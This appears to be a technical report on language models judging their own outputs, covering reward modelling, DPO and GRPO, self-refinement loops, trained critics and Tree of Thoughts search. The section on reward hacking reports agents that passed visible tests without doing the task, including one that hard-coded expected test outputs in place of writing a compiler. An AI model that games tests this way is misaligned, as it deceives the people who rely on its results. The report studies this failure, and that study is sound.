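# Foundation models as their own critics: self-generated reward at inference time and in training

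## What it means for a model to be its own critic

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The most familiar kind is the language model, which takes a prompt and produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It can also assess text, including its own. A model is its own critic when researchers use its assessments of its own answers to guide revisions, pick the best of several attempts, or supply the reward in further training. The usual alternative is a reward model, a separate network trained on human preferences to score answers.

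### Rewards and where they come from

Reinforcement learning scores a system's actions with a number, called the reward, and trains the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. In its acting role, the system is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In chess, the rules determine the reward, but no such rules exist for a request like "explain this contract in plain words", so someone has to build a scorer.

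Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first fine-tune the model on good example answers. They then sample pairs of answers to the same prompt, and people mark the better one of each pair. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, turns these choices into scores. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that only the difference between two scores matters:

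$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a 50% chance and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training the reward model means adjusting $r$ until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

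The network that computes $r$ is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number.

In the last stage the policy learns to earn a high score without straying far from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

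$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by 1, the optimum favours the higher-scoring one by 2.7 to 1 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 to 1 when $\beta = 0.1$. When $\beta$ is small, a small scoring error can therefore make the wrong answer nearly certain. An answer that the starting model would never give keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

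Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the last equation for $r$ and put the result into the Bradley-Terry loss, where $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

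DPO uses the policy's own probabilities as the score, so it doesn't need a separate reward network. It still relies on people to judge which responses are better.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the reinforcement learning and simplifies it. The policy answers the same question several times, a scorer gives each answer a reward $r_i$, and each answer's "advantage" is its standing within the group:

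$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, within limits on the size of each step. If two of eight answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the two have advantages of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. If all eight receive the same reward, their advantages are all zero and the group provides no training signal.

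GRPO works the same way whatever the source of $r_i$. The reward can be a learned score or a verifiable reward, which comes from a program outside the model that compares the final answer with a known one or runs unit tests on code. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which scores mathematical answers with a rule-based checker, omits the KL penalty, and *AgentMath* (2025) drops it to encourage exploration. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify with a rule than with a learned scorer, because a comparison with the right answer stays accurate however far the policy moves.

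### What kind of critic

The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function that estimates the remaining reward partway through an output. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on human feedback, uses such an estimate as a baseline to judge whether an outcome was better than expected. According to *DeepSeekMath*, this value network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only at the last token. GRPO replaces the value network's estimate with the group's average reward.

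In this report, a critic is a model that reads an output and judges it. In reinforcement learning, the word also refers to a value network, which estimates expected reward. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with both kinds in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a language model to review code, first with PPO, but found the value network's estimates too noisy and switched to GRPO, which doesn't use a value network.

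A judgement can take several forms. The model may give a verdict ("correct") or a score, say from 1 to 10. It may write a critique, with or without a verdict at the end; a generative reward model writes out its evaluation before it scores. Or researchers may ignore what the model writes and read its token probabilities. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, show a model a question with an answer and compute

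$$\frac{P(\text{"Correct"})}{P(\text{"Correct"}) + P(\text{"Incorrect"})}$$

for the next token. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of learning from rewards, points out that numbers slot easily into reinforcement learning but carry little information, while critiques carry more and may need processing before an algorithm can use them.

A critique must detect an error and help the policy correct it. Xie and colleagues measured this on CodeContests, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, where Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% at the first attempt. When the model criticised and revised its own solutions, the rate rose only to 8.36%, because revision repaired 2.30% of the solutions but broke 1.82%. When the model could use test results in its critiques, it reached 11.76% without being trained as a critic. A critic trained with unit-test rewards reached the same rate without seeing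 any test results, and 15.15% after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain on these problems came from outside information, provided either during training or at inference time.

### Degrees of "own"

In the strict sense, a model is its own critic when the same weights produce an answer under one prompt and judge it under another. In a looser sense, the critic can be a recent snapshot of the model that scores answers while training continues to update the policy. Many systems use a different model as the judge, sometimes one related to the policy, but that judge is not a self-critic.

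Published work often blurs these cases. Wu's survey defines self-rewarding as a language model critiquing its own outputs, but it includes a method that it describes as fine-tuning a reward model on synthetic answer pairs. Xie and colleagues started their critic from the same weights as the code generator but trained only the critic, so the two became different models. Even in the loop that Song and colleagues formalise as self-improvement, a model judges its own answers and its successor learns from them, so after the first update the judge is an earlier copy of the model being trained.

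*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) draws the clearest distinction in the literature between a model judging itself and judging others. It compares a model judging itself, models of other sizes from its family, and models from other families. It has no separate category for snapshots of the same model. Because it treats the base and post-trained versions of a model as different families, a copy from before post-training would count as a model from another family.

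### Why judging might be easier than producing

A model's judgement of its own work is useful only if it adds information the work does not already reflect. The usual reason for thinking it does is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) calls this the working premise of training on verifiable rewards and of best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates several answers and keeps the one that scores highest.

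Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three versions of the premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one. The computational version comes from complexity theory. For many problems, such as sudoku, checking a proposed solution is much faster than finding one. The factual version resembles the way people find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it. To answer a yes-or-no question, the model chooses between two tokens, whereas to produce a full answer it must generate a sequence from its whole vocabulary, with a chance of error at each step. The aesthetic version is that people can recognise good prose they could not have written. This version is the hardest to test because there is no agreed measure of quality.

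A particular model may still be no better at judging answers than at producing them. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compared three tasks on MMLU-Pro (exam questions across many subjects) and MATH (competition problems). Picking the right option from a list was much easier than the other two tasks, but judging a single proposed answer was nearly as hard as producing one. Judging may therefore seem easier partly because the right answer is among the options. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) removed that help by asking models to choose among answers they had generated themselves, and reported that they struggle to do so. Models can even be worse at judging than at producing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* cites work in which language models were better at writing test oracles, the expected results in software tests, than at telling which oracles were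 correct.

### Measuring the gap

Song and colleagues gave the question a number, the generation-verification gap. Let $f$ be the model that produces answers, $g$ the model that judges them, and $J$ the average true quality. Then

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

where $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ stands for the answers of $f$ after filtering or weighting by the scores of $g$. For a self-critic, $g = f$. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 attempts right and its own check accepts 60 attempts, 36 of them right. Accuracy among the accepted attempts is 60%, so the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides each question's gain by the room left for improvement, here 50 points, which gives 20%.

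*RankAlign* (2025) uses the similar term "generator-validator gap" for a different concept, the disagreement between a model's roles as generator and validator. It measures this gap by correlating the log-odds that each role assigns to the same answers, so a model can have no gap even when both roles are wrong.

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have had no instruction training, from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model gave 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, for example, Qwen-1.5 reasoned in writing, scored each answer from 1 to 10, and kept those that scored 8 or more.

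| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.31 | −0.01 | −0.13 |
| 1.8 billion | 32.81 | 0.95 | 3.10 |
| 4 billion | 50.21 | 2.14 | 6.92 |
| 7 billion | 53.17 | 1.84 | 5.50 |
| 14 billion | 63.87 | 1.69 | 8.00 |
| 32 billion | 70.25 | 1.84 | 8.40 |
| 72 billion | 74.55 | 2.47 | 14.96 |

The absolute gap barely changes above 4 billion parameters. The relative gap grows, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it is linear in the logarithm of pre-training compute. They call the growth monotonic, but the relative gap dips at 7 billion parameters, and the growth was not always monotonic in their instruction-tuned models. Their claim that small models cannot improve themselves also needs qualifying, because the form of the judgement and the threshold can matter as much as the model. When the judgement came from token probabilities,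 Qwen-2 with 0.5 billion parameters gained between 3.4 and 4.6 points at three of four thresholds and lost 6.6 at the fourth.

On some tasks, models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model had a gap below one point, including the 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues reason that checking adds nothing here because a model either knows the fact or doesn't. A task can also be easy to check in principle but too hard for a given model to check. Sudoku solutions are in theory much easier to check than to find, yet on 4-by-4 puzzles only the largest models gained. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model went from 8.8% to about 26%, while the smaller Qwen-2 models did not improve.

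Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts and found that the models learned to verify a fact before they could state it. With enough exposure, the gap between the two abilities usually closed, but further training on unrelated material reopened it. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 showed the same pattern on real data. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right half the time, but when shown proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

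The two results are compatible because Song and colleagues filtered the model's own answers, whose errors the model already finds plausible, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the candidates, including the right one. The latter showed that models can recognise facts they fail to recall, but they did not test best-of-n selection, so their work leaves open whether a self-critic could use this ability to improve its answers. They also found that after training replaced a fact with a new version, models stated the new version but still accepted both, so a model judging facts could accept the old one.

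Lu and colleagues, who studied 37 models on nine benchmarks, present a sharper challenge to self-criticism. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. This measure is close to the gap of Song and colleagues. Self-judgement gave the smallest gains, and for the strong reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek they were minimal. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check themselves while they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, against 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases is a crude test, but if these models do check themselves, their answers may already include the gain that separate judging would have given. That would explain why Song and colleagues, working with older base models, saw the relative gap grow with scale.

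### What a self-critic saves and what it risks

A learned reward model needs human comparisons, which are slow and expensive to collect, and it is a second network to train and keep in memory. It also becomes less reliable as the policy changes and produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *DeepSeekMath* addressed this by retraining the reward model on new outputs from the policy, mixed with 10% of older data. A self-critic that shares the policy's weights needs no new labels or second network. It also changes along with the policy, which helps it keep up with new kinds of answers but can also cause its judgments to drift.

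The main risk is that producer and judge make the same mistakes. A model that misreads a problem while solving it may well misread it again while checking. Lu and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared 21 post-trained models. Better solvers accepted wrong answers from themselves and their own model family more often, and wrong answers from other families slightly less often. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which studied 14 open models and GPT-4o, found that judging skill generally rises with solving skill, but that stronger producers' errors are harder to detect. As a self-critic improves, it therefore gets better at judging, but its own errors also become harder to detect.

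Training reinforces the errors that the model and its judge share, because the policy moves towards whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers. If the judge mostly approves what the model already favours, training only makes the model favour those answers more strongly. When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and retraining, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right also fell, which suggests that the model was settling on wrong answers to some questions. This loss of variety disappeared when they filtered Qwen-1.5 7B's answers with the true solutions, but returned when they used the 72-billion-parameter model as the judge. The stronger outside judge also accepted some wrong answers, and the smaller model learned to give them.

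## Self-Refine and Reflexion: a model criticises and rewrites its answer

A model can be a useful critic of its own answers without any change to its weights. It answers, rereads the answer under a second prompt, writes down what is wrong and tries again. Much later work builds on two versions of this loop, Self-Refine and Reflexion, both from March 2023. By October of that year, other researchers were disputing whether the loop works on reasoning problems. The dispute was largely about how the model finds out that its answer is wrong.

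### Draft, critique, rewrite

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, give one language model $M$ three prompts, which ask for a draft, for feedback on the draft, and for a rewrite. With $x$ for the task and $\|$ for joining pieces of text, the loop is

$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \| x), \qquad fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \| x \| y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \| x \| y_0 \| fb_0 \| \dots \| y_t \| fb_t)$$

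The rewrite prompt includes all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. Refinement ends after a fixed number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. The only human guidance is a handful of worked examples in each prompt, which steer the model towards feedback that identifies a passage and how to change it. In one case, the model had written a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one by one. Its feedback was that the loop was slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N+1)/2, which the model used in its rewrite.

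Madaan and colleagues tried the method on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. These are the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Code readability | share of well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
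| Writing with 20–30 required words | coverage | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | share of programs optimised | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | share solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

The preference rows compare the two versions directly, so the 49-point gain for dialogue means that the refined reply won about three comparisons in four. The judge for dialogue was GPT-4, which had also written, criticised and rewritten the replies. Madaan and colleagues checked its preferences against human preferences on part of the data and report a correlation of 71% for dialogue and 82% for sentiment. In another test, people preferred the refined output even to all four of ChatGPT's independent first drafts, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from extra attempts.

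The gains depended on the quality of the feedback. On sentiment reversal, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When Madaan and colleagues read 35 failures, they traced 61% to feedback that proposed the wrong fix, 33% to feedback that mislocated the error, and only 6% to the model misapplying good feedback. Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, coverage of the required words rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one rewrite, and the third rewrite added only 3 points. A weaker model, Vicuna-13B, couldn't run the loop because it failed to produce feedback in the required format and often ignored good feedback that the researchers supplied.

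Self-Refine barely improved accuracy on arithmetic. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of its solutions. When an outside source told ChatGPT which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by more than 5 points, so the model could apparently fix some mistakes that it couldn't find on its own.

### Attempts with a memory

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to multi-step tasks that the model can attempt more than once. An actor attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, often only as pass or fail. A language model then reads the attempt and the score, writes a short reflection on what went wrong, and adds it to a memory of at most three entries. The actor starts over with that memory in its prompt, and the cycle repeats until the evaluator accepts an attempt. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement because the text in memory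 changes the actor's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning would change its weights.

In one Reflexion run on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played out in text, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It searched six drawers, found a mug, carried it to the wrong desk and failed. It then wrote a reflection noting that the lamp had been on desk 1 and that it should go there first next time. Its second attempt succeeded in a few moves.

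In Reflexion, the evaluator and the amount of outside help varied by task. In ALFWorld, the environment signalled when a task was complete, and a hand-written rule triggered a reflection when the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program compared each answer with the known one and reported whether the agent had failed. GPT-4, with the relevant passages in its prompt, improved from 68% to 80% accuracy. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong, so its accuracy couldn't fall. Reflection still improved accuracy by 8 points more than simply showing the agent its last attempt.

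For programming, the model wrote up to six tests and a computer ran them, so the signal came only partly from the model. GPT-4 rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on the similar MBPP. The tests explain the difference, because about 1% of the programs that passed them were wrong on HumanEval, compared with 16% on MBPP. The agent submitted those wrong programs without checking them further. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were actually correct.

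Shinn and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time, testing on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. Removing the written reflection brought the score back to 60%. Removing the tests instead lowered it to 52%, because the agent couldn't tell when a program was finished and went on to damage working code. In WebShop, a simulated online store, even the full method showed no sign of improvement after four trials, so Shinn and colleagues stopped there.

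### Without an answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested how much self-correction helps when the model isn't told whether its answer is right. They prompted each model to answer, review its answer and report problems, and answer again, for up to two rounds. In one condition, they used the true answer as an oracle and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. In the other, which they call intrinsic self-correction, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models on 200 random questions from each (100 for HotpotQA).

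| Model | Benchmark | First answer (%) | With oracle stopping (%) | Unaided, after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every gain in the oracle column is a loss in the last column. An oracle can raise accuracy a lot even without self-criticism, just by revealing which answers are wrong. On CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, GPT-3.5 first got 24.2% of the questions wrong. A program that then guessed at random among the remaining options would find the right answer within two tries half the time, which would raise accuracy to 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% GPT-3.5 reached with self-criticism.

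The losses came from right answers that the model abandoned. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed its answer, it went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. An invented word problem shows how this can happen. A baker makes 48 rolls, sells half of them in the morning and a quarter of the rest in the afternoon. How many are left? Suppose the model subtracts 24 and then 12 from 48 and answers 12. In its critique, it notes that the quarter applies to the 24 remaining rolls, not all 48, and it rewrites the answer to the correct 18. Now suppose its first answer was 18. Because it is prompted to find serious problems, the model claims that the solution should have taken a quarter of all 48 rolls, and it rewrites the answer to 12. Both critiques are specific and easy to act on, and a reader who couldn't solve the problem would have no way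 to choose between them. An oracle would have prevented the second critique by stopping the loop at 18.

Xie and colleagues describe repeated revision with two rates, which make the trade-off exact. Let $a$ be the accuracy before a round, $k$ the chance that a right answer stays right and $r$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. After the round, accuracy is

$$a' = a\,k + (1-a)\,r$$

Revision raises accuracy $a$ only if $(1-a)\,r > a\,(1-k)$, where $r$ is the share of wrong answers the model corrects and $k$ is the share of right answers it keeps. A model that is right 90% of the time must therefore correct wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones. If $r$ and $k$ stay constant, accuracy approaches $r/(1-k+r)$ over many rounds, whatever its starting value. In their simulations, Xie and colleagues gave a weak critic $k = 0.7$ and $r = 0.15$, which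 leads to 33%. Accuracy would therefore rise for a model that starts at 10% but fall for one that starts at 60%. Oracle stopping sets $k$ to 1, so accuracy can't fall.

Huang and colleagues made two further criticisms of the earlier work. First, multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model criticise one another's answers before settling on one, was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of independent answers. With nine responses per question on GSM8K, debate reached 83.0% and the majority vote reached 88.2%. Second, Self-Refine's writing task asks for a text that includes all the required words, and they found that the feedback prompt explained this better than the first prompt did. In their rerun with the original prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before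 any self-correction, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1.

This is strong evidence against unaided self-correction in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, which fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. The evidence is weaker for the better models. GPT-4-Turbo lost 1.5 points on GSM8K, or three questions out of 200, and only one question when prompted simply to verify the answer and explain. These losses are small enough to suggest only that reviewing didn't help that model. The result also doesn't apply to Self-Refine's gains on dialogue and acronyms, where there is no single right answer to abandon and a critique can identify a desired quality that the first draft lacked.

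### Newer models

These accuracies are out of date, since all of the models are from 2023. Newer models solve far more problems at the first attempt, and the inequality above shows that this makes unaided revision harder to justify unless the critic also improves. The evidence on reasoning models is mostly indirect but consistent with this. Lu and colleagues found almost no gain when such models judged their finished answers.

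*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) tests this more directly with agents, which work through a task by calling tools. The agent could ask a critic for advice up to three times per task, and in some runs the critic was the same model under a different prompt. On MuSiQue, where each question needs evidence from several passages, Kimi K3's score fell from 38.6% to 30.2% when it advised itself. When it had to search Wikipedia for the passages, its score went from 20.1% to 18.8%, a change within the margin of error. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, improved from 10.4% to 16.1% on the Wikipedia version, barely changed on the first version and lost 3.6 points in ALFWorld.

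The limit on context length may explain part of Kimi K3's loss, since each critique took up space in a prompt limited to 8,192 tokens. It can't explain all of it, because a critic trained for the job worked under the same limit and raised Kimi K3 to 51.0%. So in 2026 a strong model's agents could still benefit from good advice, but the model didn't reliably provide it when only prompted to.

### Training the critic

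The main reply to Huang and colleagues has been that models can learn to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains one model over two attempts at the same problem. It rewards correct answers and adds a bonus when the second attempt improves on the first. After training, the second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than the first on MATH. The model corrected 14.5% of its wrong answers, up from 9.5% before training. The share of right answers that it turned wrong changed more, falling from 15.8% to 1.4%. SCoRe therefore mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone, which Huang and colleagues had found that models failed to do.

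SCoRe's model corrects itself without help at test time, but it learned to do so from known answers and had to practise on its own mistakes. Fine-tuning the model on ready-made corrections instead let it repair a fixed set of faulty programs nearly as well, but made it worse at correcting its own programs.

Other researchers train a separate critic and leave the answering model as it is. In CTRL, Xie and colleagues' method, a critic writes a critique of a program and a fixed generator revises the program. The critic earns 1 if the revision passes all unit tests and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to grade the critique itself. The critic first learns to imitate critiques that the untrained model wrote with access to test results. After imitation alone, revisions on CodeContests fixed 3.52% of programs and broke 3.03%, and the final pass rate was the same as with the untrained model. Reinforcement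 learning raised repairs to 4.73% and cut breakage to 0.85%, which brought the pass rate to 11.76%. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator that it hadn't trained with.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, found a weakness in rewards of this kind. With $o(y)$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $y$ for the first answer and $y'$ for the revision, they tried three rewards for a critic of GSM8K solutions:

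- $o(y')$, which pays for a correct revision
- $o(y') - o(y)$, which pays for improvement
- a graded reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer right, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for any wrong revision

The first two rewards made the critic cautious: it learned to protect right answers but repaired few wrong ones. They had similar effects, as expected, because $o(y)$ is already fixed when the critic writes, so subtracting it doesn't change which critique scores best. The graded reward made the critic aggressive, and it led the model to abandon more right answers. In all three cases, the critic got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

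Their remedy is to train judgement first. In the first stage the critic earns 1 when its verdict on the original answer matches the truth. In the second stage it maximises

$$o(y') + \beta_1\, d - \beta_2\, \mathrm{KL}$$

where $d$ is the first-stage reward and the KL term holds the critic near the model that came out of the first stage. This is regularisation in the service of judgement: it stops the critic from trading accurate verdicts for revisions that happen to turn out well. With Qwen2.5-3B on MATH, the critic's verdicts were right 82.8% of the time, against 69.3% for a critic trained the CTRL way, and accuracy after revision was 48.6% against 46.1%. Much better judgement thus bought only a modest gain in answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Xi and colleagues report a gain of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

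Polezhaev and colleagues apply the outcome reward to agents. Their method, Caddie, stops an agent at a random step, has the critic write several pieces of advice, lets the agent finish the task under each one and uses the final success rate as the critic's reward. When Qwen3-4B was both the agent and the critic's starting point, success rose from 21.6% to 46.9% on MuSiQue and from 23.8% to 49.7% in ALFWorld. Training the agent itself on MuSiQue until it stopped improving raised its success to 49.7%, and a critic trained for that agent added another 13.9 points. The advice didn't always transfer, and on one web-search benchmark it lowered a larger model's success from 48.8% to 44.5%. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that on short tasks without tools, a critic could earn its reward by solving the problem and dictating the answer instead of criticising.

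All of these methods need a task with a checkable outcome. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, work on creative writing and research reports, which have no such outcome. They first showed that a critique can't be graded on its own. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge model rated more highly, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger writers given the same critique improved a good deal. They therefore have a judge model read the task, draft, critique and revision together. The judge rates whether the critique found a real fault, whether the writer followed it, whether that aspect of the text improved and whether the text still fits the task. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward.

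After each round of critic training, the writer learns by DPO to prefer its improved revisions to its drafts. The critic then trains again on the updated writer. Constitutional AI had earlier used critique and revision as training data. The Qwen3-8B writer's WritingBench score rose from 72.33 to 76.72. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was also more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training.

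Of these trained critics, only SCoRe's is strictly a self-critic, since the others have their own weights. As a group, they support the claim that reinforcement learning can teach a model to give or use corrections, provided that something other than its own evaluation determines which corrections worked. This is a narrower claim than that models can correct themselves.

### When the score rises and the work does not

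When refinement relies on the model's own judgment, repeating it encourages reward hacking, in which the measured score rises but the task isn't done any better. This can happen without any training. The model's score for an essay can be treated as the essay's real quality plus a bias, such as a preference for confident tone and ornate phrasing. Early critiques identify real faults, so the revisions raise both quality and bias. Once those faults are fixed, the revisions that still raise the score mostly do so by increasing the bias. Over four rounds, the model's scores might be 6, 7, 8 and 9, while human readers would give 6, 7, 7 and 6. The critiques make this easier because they describe explicitly what raises the score.

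Madaan and colleagues noticed that a rewrite can improve one aspect of a text and spoil another, so they had the model score each aspect and used those scores to pick the output. This helps if the scores are accurate, but it also favours outputs with qualities the model overrates.

An evaluation that uses the same judge can't detect the problem. In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on scores, suggestions and rewritten answers from GPT-5, then had GPT-5 compare the critic's rewrites with the originals. GPT-5 rated 73% of the rewrites as better and about 7% as worse. Some of that margin may reflect real improvement and some may reflect GPT-5's preferences, and the comparison can't separate the two. Kim and colleagues' training reward carries a similar risk. They measured the results with each benchmark's own evaluator, but most of those evaluators are also language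 models.

Automated tests are harder to game than a model's own criticism, but refinement can still exploit their gaps. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could revise their code against visible tests of individual features, and hidden tests then combined those features as a real user would. Every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. In the most blatant case, Codex was asked to write a C compiler but instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search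 procedure discarded it because its visible score was lower.

Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often the agents built each feature separately, and the features failed when a hidden test combined them. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. More rounds of refinement didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on. Adding visible tests that combined features shrank the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

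## Tree of Thoughts: a model scores the branches of its own search

In Self-Refine and Reflexion, the model judges an answer only after finishing it, when an early mistake may already have ruined it. A model can also judge partial answers, and a search program can use those judgements to decide which answers to continue. The best-known version of this idea is *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which one language model both proposes the steps and scores them.

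### Propose, evaluate, choose

The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A model that writes a single chain commits itself to each step as it goes. Yao and colleagues instead treat the steps, which they call thoughts, as branches of a tree. Each node is a partial solution $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$, made up of the problem $x$ and the thoughts so far. The search repeats three operations:

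1. The model proposes several possible next thoughts for a partial solution.
2. Under another prompt, the same model evaluates the results. It can rate each one separately, from 1 to 10 or as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", or it can compare them all and vote for the best.
3. A program chooses what to expand. In breadth-first search it keeps the best $b$ partial solutions at each level. In depth-first search it follows the most promising one until the answer is complete or the model rates the branch as hopeless, then backtracks to the previous node and tries another branch.

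A thought must be large enough to judge and small enough for the model to produce varied alternatives. A single token is usually too short to show where a solution is heading, and a whole book is too long for the model to generate several good versions. Voting among candidates suits qualities such as coherence, which are easier to compare than to score.

### The Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, using each number once. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution starts with 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Then 10 − 4 = 6 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 = 24. A model that starts with 4 + 9 can no longer succeed, because 10, 13 and 13 can't make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's chain-of-thought attempts had failed in this way by the end of the first step.

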